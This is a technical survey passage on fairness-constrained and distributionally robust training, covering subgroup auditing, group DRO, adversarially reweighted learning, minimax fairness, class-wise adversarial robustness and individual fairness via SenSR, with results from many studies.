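A fairness constraint can't require equal treatment for every possible subgroup, because one of them consists of exactly the people the model got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups defined by a simple rule on protected attributes, such as "blue and female" or a weighted sum of attributes above a threshold. They measure unfairness to a group as its share of the population times the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate. For blue women that is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. This definition gives very small groups little protection, since a group of 1% with a 50-point gap scores only 0.005. Some such allowance is unavoidable, because a small group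 has too few people in the sample to estimate its rate reliably.

The auditor has to find the group with the highest score. Thirty yes-or-no attributes define over a billion combinations, so it can't check them one by one. But an unfair group is also a way of predicting the model's decisions. Someone who guesses "approved" for blue men and "rejected" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. More generally, if the model approves half of all applicants, guessing from a group in this way is right with probability

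$$\tfrac12+2\times\text{unfairness}$$

For a group with a low approval rate, the guesses are reversed. Searching for unfair groups therefore means searching for a simple rule that predicts the decisions better than chance.

Learning theorists call this problem weak agnostic learning, "agnostic" because it does not assume that any simple rule fits the data perfectly. They had already shown that it is hard in the worst case, even for combinations of yes-or-no attributes and for linear thresholds. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, therefore, no polynomial-time auditing algorithm can always find the unfair group, even when the model is fixed.

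The equivalence is also useful because it lets ordinary learning methods such as logistic regression serve as auditors, and these methods often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case. However, an unfair group may exist even if they don't find one. The unfairness they find is only a lower bound on the maximum, like the loss that PGD finds.

### Learning against the auditor

To train a fair model, Kearns and colleagues let the learner choose classifiers and the auditor choose groups. They proved that a version of this game reaches a nearly optimal mixture of classifiers in polynomial time. In each round, the learner trains on the penalties accumulated so far plus random noise, and the auditor picks the group that the current mixture treats worst.

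The proof assumes that both players have an oracle, a procedure that always finds the best classifier or the worst group. For the classes of groups above, this is the problem that is hard in the worst case, so the theorem relies on the oracle to solve it. Even with an oracle, the proof requires more than six million rounds for 1,994 records, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, and each round trains many classifiers.

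The experiments used fictitious play, in which each player responds to the other's whole history. In each round, the learner trains one classifier against the average of all penalties so far, and the auditor looks for the group treated worst by an equal mixture of all classifiers so far. This takes only one search per player per round, but it is guaranteed to converge only in the limit. The experiments also used linear regression in place of both oracles.

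The main dataset described 1,994 US communities, and the task was to predict which were in the top 30% for violent crime. The auditor could define groups using 18 attributes, mostly about race, and looked for unequal false positive rates. The most accurate model had 12% error and unfairness of about 0.026, equivalent to a 26-point gap in false positive rates for a group whose low-crime communities made up 10% of the dataset. Reducing unfairness below 0.005 raised the error to 16%, and removing it raised the error to about 21%, compared with 30% for always predicting low crime.

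Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) checked the regression auditor in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*. They used only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and black residents, and tested about 400 groups by brute force. At first the model wrongly flagged mostly white communities more often than others. By round 7 the bias had reversed, and by round 13 it had switched back. These swings shrank, and after about 1,300 rounds the highest unfairness of any group had fallen from 0.028 to below 0.0028, so the auditor missed little unfairness in this small case.

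They also tested whether constraints on single attributes would be enough in practice. On three of four datasets, their version of Agarwal and colleagues' method left clearly more subgroup unfairness than fictitious play did. On the fourth, a dataset of law students, fairness on each attribute also produced subgroup fairness. Gerrymandering can therefore arise unintentionally from ordinary training.

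Fictitious play did not always settle. On a sample of 2,021 people from the Adult income data, error was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds. All of these results were measured on the training data, so they don't measure performance on new cases.

### When no single network will do

Agarwal and Kearns could rely on a saddle point because mixing classifiers makes the Lagrangian linear in the learner's choice. Training a single neural network gives no such assurance. Suppose a model has one weight w between 0 and 1, a loss of 1 − w² and the constraint w ≤ 0.5. The best permitted weight is 0.5, with a loss of 0.75. But for every λ, the Lagrangian

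$$1-w^2+\lambda(w-0.5)$$

is lowest at w = 0 or w = 1. The learner jumps to 1 when λ is below 1 and to 0 when it is above 1, and never chooses 0.5.

In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) gave a two-dimensional example of this failure. A mixture that uses w = 0 and w = 1 equally often again solves it, meeting the constraint on average with an average loss of 0.5. Cotter et al. also proved that the learner never needs to mix more than m + 1 models for m constraints, so a developer with two constraints could keep three networks instead of thousands.

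### Counting decisions without a gradient

Like an error count, an approval rate adds up yes-or-no decisions and so has no useful gradient. The usual remedy replaces each decision with a smooth score between 0 and 1, but equal average scores do not guarantee equal approval rates. If two women each score 0.6 and two men score 0.9 and 0.3, both groups average 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the bank approves both women and only one man.

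The difference matters because legal standards often concern actual decisions. Under US employment guidelines, for instance, the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. A lender held to the same standard would fail with approval rates of 38% and 56% for two groups, whatever their average scores.

Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the learner needs a gradient, since the auditor can update its multipliers directly from the counts. They give the learner a smooth substitute for the constraint, called a proxy constraint, and let the auditor enforce the real one. If approval rates are still unequal when the average scores match, the auditor keeps raising the penalty. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) extends this approach to other goals that depend on decision rates, such as recall, the share of true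 cases that a classifier finds.

The two players now have different objectives, as in Robey and colleagues' later proposal for attacks on images. Finding an ordinary equilibrium of such a game is computationally hard in general. Cotter and colleagues proved that a weaker equilibrium, which an algorithm can find efficiently, still gives a nearly optimal mixture that nearly satisfies the real constraints. To reach this equilibrium, the auditor must follow a rule with low swap regret, meaning that the auditor could not have done much better by replacing every use of one constraint with another.

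### Constraints that hold only in training

For simple models, theory offers some assurance that fairness constraints met on the training data will approximately hold on new data. In the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, the extra violation on new data typically shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so it is about ten times larger for a group with 100 training examples than for one with 10,000. Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, which makes this assurance much weaker.

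In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise five conditions in chest X-rays. They measured how often it ranked a random X-ray with a condition above one without it, and compared the results for men and women. The gaps below are averages over the five conditions.

| Training | Gap on training X-rays | Gap on test X-rays |
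|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.002 | 0.047 |
| Penalty for unequal losses | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| Penalty for breaking demographic parity | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Penalty for breaking equalised odds | 0.002 | 0.087 |

Two of the three penalties were associated with a wider gap on new X-rays, though the test set had only 234 images, so the exact figures are unreliable. The underlying problem is visible in the training column, where the ordinary network already looked almost perfectly fair, leaving the penalties little to correct. Cherepanova and colleagues used penalties with fixed weights, but an auditor choosing multipliers would have had just as little to penalise.

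Computing the penalties on separate validation images did not help either, and the test gaps were 0.054 to 0.091. When a face recognition network was trained to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people in the training set, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on people outside it.

For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the one penalty that seemed to work on X-rays reduced the gap between the sexes from 0.088 to 0.016 but widened the gaps between age groups. This is the gerrymandering problem again, with age as the unconstrained attribute.

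### Methods for networks in 2025

In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) found no algorithm with a convergence guarantee for the full problem, in which the network has kinks and the program estimates the loss and the constraints from small batches. They compared several methods anyway on census data for 17,917 people in Oklahoma. A small network predicted whether each person earned over $50,000, and the constraint limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. The scores below are averages over ten runs on test data. A score of zero would be perfectly fair.

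| Method | Departure from demographic parity | Departure from equalised odds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.098 | 0.155 | 20.9% |
| Fixed fairness penalty | 0.091 | 0.141 | 21.1% |
| Switching subgradient | 0.103 | 0.168 | 21.2% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 | 0.123 | 23.9% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.058 | 0.114 | 24.4% |
| SSL-ALM | 0.083 | 0.108 | 22.3% |

SSL-ALM offers the best compromise. It adds two terms to the Lagrangian, a squared penalty on violations and a term that keeps the weights near a running average of their past values. Its theory assumes linear constraints, and the constraints here are not linear. The plain augmented Lagrangian, which lacks the second term, came closer to demographic parity but made more errors. It also made the meaning of a prediction differ much more between the groups than ordinary training did (0.221 compared with 0.061).

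The switching method reduces the loss when the constraint nearly holds, and reduces the constraint violation when it doesn't. It kept the two groups' losses closest together, but its decisions were slightly less equal across groups than those from ordinary training. This suggests that equal losses are a poor substitute for equal decision rates, and supports Cotter and colleagues' argument that the auditor should count actual decisions.

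In a second test, with five categories of marital status, a well-tuned fixed penalty did about as well as the constrained methods. But its results depended heavily on the penalty's weight, and finding a good weight took preliminary runs. With a constraint, the developer states the permitted gap directly and the auditor sets the weight.

Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, give a reason to worry less about missing saddle points in large networks. In the one-weight example, the best permitted loss is 0.75, but the auditor can force the learner's Lagrangian up to only 0.5. They proved that this difference, called the duality gap, shrinks under certain conditions as the model becomes rich enough to approximate any function. However, richer models need more data, and exact equality requires stronger assumptions than a limit with some slack.

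Their algorithm raises or lowers each multiplier in proportion to the violation of its constraint and, in practice, takes one gradient step on the network between updates. They tested it on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, using smooth stand-ins for the decision rates. Requiring exact demographic parity left gaps between groups about as small as a tolerance of 0.0001 did, while a tolerance of 0.01 left noticeably larger gaps. The developer could also set the rate of positive predictions. Requiring 50% in every group gave the same test accuracy as requiring parity alone, but requiring 10% or 90% produced models that gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

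These runs produced a single usable network without mixing, so a bank using it wouldn't have to explain random decisions. The convergence theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it covers the average value of the Lagrangian over all rounds, not the fairness of the last network. A developer who keeps only the last network still has to measure its decision rates on new data, including the rates for combinations of attributes.

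## Training for the worst-off group or class

A fairness constraint limits the gap between groups, so a model can satisfy it by performing equally badly for all of them. A developer can instead minimise the loss of whichever group fares worst. The adversary then sets each group's weight in training, shifting weight towards the groups with high losses.

The general form is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), in which the learner minimises its expected loss under the worst data distribution in a stated set 𝒬:

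$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

The set 𝒬 limits the adversary as the perturbation set does, but here the adversary changes how common each kind of example is without changing the examples themselves. If 𝒬 is too large, training prepares the model for data that will never occur, and the model does worse on realistic data.

### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, kept the set small by allowing only mixtures of known groups. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Giving that group all the weight at every step can make training unstable, so their program moves the weights gradually. It starts with equal weights that add up to 1 and repeats four steps:

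1. Compute the model's loss on examples from each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e raised to the power of η times its loss, where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move the model's weights a small step against the gradient of the weighted loss.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, equal weights and a step size of 1. The weights become 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61 and 0.5 × e^1.0 = 1.36, and dividing by the total gives 0.31 and 0.69. The weighted loss rises from 0.60 to 0.75. If the losses stay the same, a second update gives weights of 0.17 and 0.83. The weights stop changing once the two losses are equal. The procedure adds less than 5% to training time. It requires each example's group label during training, but not when the model is in use.

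Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water, so a network can do well on average by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. An ordinarily trained network classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly, but only 60.0% of those in its worst group.

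They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which few of the men are blond, and MultiNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another and can rely on words such as "never". The figures below are test accuracies for the worst group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
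| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI. The networks fitted nearly every training example, including the rare ones, so the adversary had almost no loss to reweight, much as the fairness penalties on chest X-rays had little to correct. The errors appear only on new data, where a network that has memorised 56 waterbirds on land still doesn't recognise the next one. (Waterbirds is a partial exception, with a gain of 17 points. Many different networks fit the training data perfectly, and the group weights may influence which of them training reaches.)

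Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, such as early stopping or a heavy penalty on large weights, to stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly. With a weight penalty 10,000 times the usual size on Waterbirds, group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy in the worst group, while ordinary training fell to 21.3%. A network this constrained can't fit every example, and ordinary training leaves the smallest group poorly fitted because that group hardly affects the average loss.

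Even then, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, so that the adversary puts extra weight on small groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

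A much simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often. With both methods tuned, its worst-group accuracy was close to group DRO's on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below ordinary training's 66.4% and far below group DRO's 77.7%. Equal sampling relies on small groups being the hard ones, but some are easy to fit and others need more than an equal share. If the loss is convex, some fixed weights give the same model as DRO, but finding them requires solving the DRO problem first. For neural networks, such weights may not exist.

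### When nobody knows the groups

Many services don't record their users' race or first language. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, pointed out that a model's poor performance for a group can also get worse over time. If a speech recogniser keeps misunderstanding people with a certain accent, they stop using it, and the next version has less of their speech to learn from.

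In their simulation, two groups each gain 1,000 users per round and lose a share of their existing users equal to the group's error rate. A group settles at 5,000 users if its error rate stays at 20%, and at 2,000 if it stays at 50%. The groups started at the same size with similar accuracy, but random fluctuations made one slightly smaller. Ordinary training then favoured the larger one, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost disappeared from the data.

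Hashimoto and colleagues let the adversary choose any distribution Q within a chi-square distance r of the observed one P. This distance is the average, under P, of (Q/P − 1)². If every group makes up at least a share α of users, then r = (1/α − 1)² is large enough for the set to include each group on its own. For α = 0.2, that is 16. Nobody has to say who is in which group. In practice, the learner minimises the average of

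$$\big[\max(L-\eta,\,0)\big]^2$$

where η is now a threshold. With η = 0.95, the value in the simulation, an example with a loss of 0.5 counts for nothing, one with a loss of 1.05 counts for 0.01, and one with 1.45 counts for 0.25. This kept accuracy in both groups stable at about 80%.

They also tested the method on text autocompletion, using tweets in African-American and Standard American English. A thousand crowd workers copied tweets in one dialect or the other and rated the software. In a simulation based on their answers, DRO raised minority users' median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the software from 70% to 85%. The workers didn't necessarily speak the dialect they were copying, so their ratings are indirect evidence of how the method would affect people who do.

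The weakness is that mislabelled examples also have high losses, which rise as the model improves. Training that concentrates on high losses may therefore focus on typing errors in the data. Statisticians usually give outliers less weight, which is the opposite of what DRO does. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged this, and considered their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the examples it gives more weight may not match any group that has suffered discrimination.

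Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) restricts the adversary to avoid this. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, used a second model that sees each person's unprotected features and correct label, and outputs a number f between 0 and 1. Among n examples, example i gets the weight

$$1+n\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}$$

If the adversary outputs 0.9 for one example and 0.1 for three others, the weights are 4 and 1.33. The adversary raises its output wherever it predicts large errors, but in the experiments it was a linear model. Such a model can raise the weights of everyone in a certain occupation, for example, but it can't pick out labels that are wrong at random, because no simple rule describes them. An auditor in a constraint game is limited in the same way when it may use only simply defined groups.

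Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on datasets about income (Adult), law school admissions and reoffending (COMPAS). Each score is the probability, for the worst-off group by race and sex, that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Method | Adult | Law school | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| DRO, tuned for overall score | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
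| Weighting by known group size | 0.876 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| ARL | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |

On two datasets, ARL did better than weighting that used the group labels. Its gains over ordinary training were small, however, and on COMPAS the worst-off group did slightly worse. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that COMPAS has many wrong labels. Its other features are also less predictive of race, which gives the adversary less information about group membership. When the researchers flipped labels in the Adult data, ARL and DRO did about equally well until a fifth of the labels were wrong, after which DRO deteriorated sharply. ARL deteriorated too, since it also gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, including those it gets wrong only because the label is incorrect.

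### Who loses when errors become equal

In the income experiment with a second network, error rates for women and men became nearly equal largely because the lower rates rose. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, show that minimising the highest group error leaves no group worse off than it would be under a model with equal group errors. If a model gives every group the same error g, the minimax model's highest error is at most g, because it is the lowest possible, so no group's error exceeds g. This assumes that both models come from the same class and that training finds the true optimum.

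Minimax training can give much lower errors than equalising errors across groups. On COMPAS, with groups by race and by sex, the minimax model's highest group error was about 32.5%, and other groups had errors as low as 29.5%. Equalising the errors raised every group to between 38% and 39%, including the group it was supposed to help. In data on bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups, equalising raised the errors for autumn and winter to the level of spring and summer, whose errors did not fall. All these errors were measured on training data.

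Compared with ordinary training, minimax training lowers the worst group's error but raises the average, and it usually raises another group's error too. Diana and colleagues therefore propose a version where the developer caps every group's error and the learner minimises average error under that cap. The cap can also apply to false positives, which on COMPAS are people wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend. The most accurate model had a false positive rate of 37% in its worst group. Overall error was 39% with a cap of 5%, and 44% with a cap of zero, which a model can meet by flagging nobody.

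In medical diagnosis, raising the errors of the better-served group seems to benefit no one. The case is less clear for loans and jobs, where the gap in errors between groups may itself be unjust, and minimax training can leave a wide gap.

### Adversarial training neglects cats

Adversarial training minimises an average over classes, so it can perform poorly on one class, just as ordinary training performs poorly on a group. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD attacks that changed pixels by up to 8 brightness levels. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class.

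| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

After ordinary training, robust accuracy was zero for all four classes. PGD training raised robust accuracy nearly four times as much for cars as for cats, and it lowered clean accuracy over five times as much for cats. The average robust accuracy of 43.6% doesn't show these differences. An attacker who can choose which pictures to alter will cause far more errors by altering pictures of cats than pictures of cars.

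Xu and colleagues explained the disparity with two bell-shaped classes, one more spread out than the other. For example, on a single feature, the easy class might be centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class at 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The best boundary for clean data is then at −0.34, closer to the easy class because the hard one spreads further. If an adversary can move every input by up to 1, the worst attack shifts the centres to −1 and 1. The easy class is now denser than the hard one around the midpoint, so the best boundary moves to 0.24.

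| | Easy class | Hard class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error, ordinary boundary | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| Clean error, robust boundary | 1.3% | 18.9% |
| Robust error, robust boundary | 10.8% | 35.2% |

The model explains why robust training widens the gap, but not why the easy classes also lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, relate differences in robustness to similarity between classes. Their network had a robust accuracy of 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats, and most confusion was among cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs. An attack has less distance to cover between a cat and a dog than between a ship and anything else.

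### Class weights inside the min-max problem

Xu and colleagues' Fair Robust Learning limits how far any class's clean error, and its boundary error, may exceed the average, in this case to 5 percentage points. It checks held-out pictures to find the classes that break the limit, then either increases their weight in the loss (reweighting) or lets the adversary make larger changes to their pictures during training, of at most 16 brightness levels (remargining).

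| Training | Average clean accuracy | Worst class, clean | Average robust accuracy | Worst class, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.4% | 60.9% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| Reweighting | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| Remargining | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| Both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

Reweighting helps most with clean accuracy in the worst class. But when Xu and colleagues gave more weight to the boundary error of the deer class alone, that error fell while the clean error for deer rose. Enlarging the perturbation allowance for deer reduced their boundary error without raising their clean error.

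Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning (FAAL), from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, puts the class weights q into the min-max problem itself:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q:\;\mathrm{KL}(u\Vert q)\le\tau}\;\sum_c q_c\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_c}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here P_c is the distribution of pictures in class c, and u gives every class the same weight. For each batch, the program finds damaging changes with PGD. It then measures how far, on average, the most probable wrong label is ahead of the correct one in each class, solves for the worst permitted weights, and updates the network using the weighted loss. With τ = 0, this is ordinary PGD training. Without a limit on the weights, all the weight would go to the worst class, which Zhang and colleagues consider too pessimistic. They report that FAAL can make an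 unfair robust network fair in two passes through the data, without lowering its overall clean or robust accuracy.

Zhi and colleagues replace the KL limit with a chi-square one, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' method but applied to class weights. This makes the middle problem solvable by formula. As long as no weight reaches zero, the worst weighted loss is

$$\text{average class loss}+\sqrt{r}\times\text{standard deviation of the class losses}$$

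In the earlier example, the losses of 0.2 and 1.0 have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The weights 0.31 and 0.69 have a chi-square distance of 0.144 from equal weights. The square root of this distance is 0.38, and 0.6 + 0.38 × 0.4 gives the same weighted loss of 0.75. Within this range, an adversary that reweights classes is therefore equivalent to a penalty on unequal losses.

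Another approach changes the labels. In distillation, a small network learns from a larger one's probabilities instead of from labels alone. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, concentrate these probabilities more on one class when the small network does badly on an example's class, so that it learns more from such classes. They first tested the idea without a large network, by smoothing the labels. A smoothing of 0.2 gives the correct class a target of 80% and splits the rest among the others. When they used 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones, instead of 0.2 for all, robust accuracy in the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. The average hardly changed, going from 52.1% to 52.4%.

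Judging by these results, the remedies close between a fifth and a third of the gap between the worst class and the average, with little or no loss of average robustness. Xu and colleagues' combined method cut the gap from 26 points to 17. It also raised average robust accuracy by 3.7 points, but clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Zhao and colleagues' method cut the gap from 28 points to 22. Both teams measured robustness with PGD, and a stronger attack such as AutoAttack could give lower figures, particularly for the hard classes, whose images lie closer to a decision boundary.

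### Rare classes

Outside benchmarks, hard classes are often also rare. Suppose that 90% of pictures belong to a class with a robust loss of 0.5 and 10% to one with a loss of 1.5. The average loss in training is 0.6, but an attacker doesn't have to target the classes in these proportions. If the attacker targets both equally, the average loss is 1.0.

Most earlier methods for this case adjust the network's scores for the frequency of each class. RobustLT, introduced in *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the attack instead. It lets the adversary change pictures of rare classes more than pictures of common ones, which pushes the boundary away from the rare classes. Rarity is thus another reason for remargining, besides difficulty. RobustLT also limits how much the attacked pictures change from one round of training to the next. It can be added to existing adversarial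 training methods, and its designers report gains in both robustness and balance between classes.

### Robustness and demographic parity together

A model can be equally robust across object classes, such as cats and cars, and still treat women and men differently. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) combined PGD training with a demographic parity constraint on the Adult income data. The adversary could change six numerical fields, such as age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations in the final test. The budget limited the squared difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities on attacked examples, so a budget of 0.015 allows a difference of about 12 percentage points.

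The results below are for a small neural network. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on high earners and on low earners. A positive gap means the rate is higher for men.

| Training | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Gap in positive predictions, attacked | Gap in true positive rates, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 24.2 points | 6.4 points |
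| PGD | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.9 points | 9.9 points |
| PGD with budget | 74.3% | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points |

The attack on the ordinary network widened the gap in positive predictions from 18.6 to 24.2 points. PGD training prevented most of that widening but did not reduce the original gap. The budget halved the gap but lowered balanced accuracy by about 3 points.

It also reversed the other gap, and the network now missed a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women. Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict again here because more men than women in the data have high incomes. Rivas and Frank found that part of the reversal was levelling down, meaning some of the gain in parity came from lowering rates instead of raising them.

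The evidence comes from three runs on one dataset, and the gaps in true positive rates varied by about 5 points between runs. The training attack was also weaker than the test attack, since its ten steps could move a field by at most 0.1. No run tested a parity budget without PGD training, so the results don't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from combining the two aims. A strict budget can cancel the benefit of robust training. With the tightest budget, logistic regression's gap in positive predictions fell to 0.25 points under attack, but its balanced accuracy was 59.0%, compared with 64.1% for a model with no defence.

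## Treating similar people alike by perturbing protected features

An adversary can test a model's fairness much as Mądry and colleagues tested robustness, by altering an input and looking for a worse result. For fairness, the adversary changes details that should not affect the decision, such as an applicant's name or a gendered pronoun. The change can be any size, because a lender, for example, should ignore the name completely.

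Economists had already used this kind of test on human employers. In the best-known case, cited in *SenSeI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with typically white names received 50% more calls for interviews than those with typically African-American names.

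### A distance between people

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, defined individual fairness as the rule that similar people should get similar outcomes. Their classifier M may decide at random, so it gives each person x a probability for each outcome. It is fair if every pair of people x and y satisfies

$$D\big(M(x),M(y)\big)\le d(x,y)$$

Here d measures how different two people are for the task, from 0 to 1, and D measures how differently the classifier treats them. For a loan, D can be the difference in their probabilities of approval. If d is 0.05 for two applicants and the bank approves one with a probability of 70%, it must approve the other with a probability between 65% and 75%.

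Demographic parity doesn't ensure that similar people are treated alike. A firm can interview the right number of minority candidates but pick weak ones, then cite their poor results to justify future discrimination. Individual fairness rules this out because it forbids passing over strong minority candidates in favour of equally strong majority candidates.

Individual fairness doesn't guarantee parity either. Suppose that 90% of a minority and 10% of the majority have low credit scores, and the distance between a low scorer and a high scorer is 1. A bank can offer worse loans to all low scorers and still treat similar people alike. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest difference in outcomes that individual fairness allows between two groups equals the average distance one would have to move the members of one group to make it match the other. In this example, that is 80 percentage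 points.

They found the best fair classifier by linear programming, but only for a fixed list of people. A bank also needs a model that works for new applicants.

### How SenSR trains a model

*Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) adapts adversarial training to treat similar people alike. Its method, SenSR, first estimates protected directions, which are the ways an input can change without affecting how the person should be treated. If the protected attribute is known for some people, the developer can fit a logistic regression that predicts it from the other features and use the regression weights as a direction. Otherwise, the developer can collect groups of inputs that should be treated the same, such as a list of first names, subtract each group's average, and find the directions in which members of the same group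 differ most.

The fair distance ignores movement in these directions:

$$d(x,x')^2=(x-x')^{\top}(I-P)(x-x')$$

The matrix P keeps only the part of a change that lies along the protected directions, and I − P keeps the rest. If the first of two features is the only protected direction, I − P turns a change of (3, 0.1) into (0, 0.1), so its measured length is 0.1.

Training is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, in which the adversary may move people as long as the average squared distance stays within a budget ε. A multiplier λ sets the price of distance. For each batch, the program takes three steps:

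1. For each person x with label y, search for the altered version x′ that maximises L(θ, x′, y) − λ·d(x, x′)².
2. Raise λ if the average squared distance exceeds ε, and lower it, though never below zero, if there is budget left.
3. Move the model's weights a small step against the gradient of the loss on the altered people.

The search uses gradient steps, as PGD does, but with a penalty on distance instead of a projection. The program first searches along the protected directions alone, where moves incur no penalty, and then in all directions.

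For example, suppose a bank scores applicants on repayment history q and neighbourhood p, both between −1 and 1, and neighbourhood is a close proxy for race. One model gives a score of q + 2p and another gives 2q. One applicant has q = 1 and p = 1 and would repay, so the loss for a score of s is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ).

| What the adversary may change | Worst loss, proxy model (q + 2p) | Worst loss, history model (2q) |
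|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Both features, by up to 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Neighbourhood, freely | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| Repayment history, freely | 0.31 | 2.13 |

Ordinary training selects the proxy model. When the adversary can change the neighbourhood freely, it moves the applicant to p = −1, which lowers the proxy model's score from 3 to −1. Adversarial training therefore selects the history model instead.

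Max-norm adversarial training, in the second row, still selects the proxy model. A change of 0.2 is too small to move anyone to a different kind of neighbourhood, and the adversary also perturbs repayment history, which ought to matter. *fAux* (2022) notes that the mathematical conditions for robustness and individual fairness are nearly identical, although one concerns anomalous inputs and the other protected attributes. The two differ in which changes the adversary may make.

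### Names and incomes

Yurochkin and colleagues trained a small network to classify words such as "smart" and "anxiety" as positive or negative, using numerical representations learned from large amounts of text. They then gave it 94 first names, which should all get the same score. The race gap below is the difference in average log-odds of "positive" between typically white and typically African-American names. The cuisine gap compares a suggestion to get Italian food with the same suggestion about Mexican food.

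| Training | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Robust, with ordinary Euclidean distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Protected directions deleted from inputs | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, directions from a list of baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, directions from the 94 test names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

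A gap of 7.01 multiplies the odds of "positive" by about 1,100, and a gap of 0.30 multiplies them by 1.35. Robust training with the ordinary distance left more than half of the race gap in place, which agrees with the lending example.

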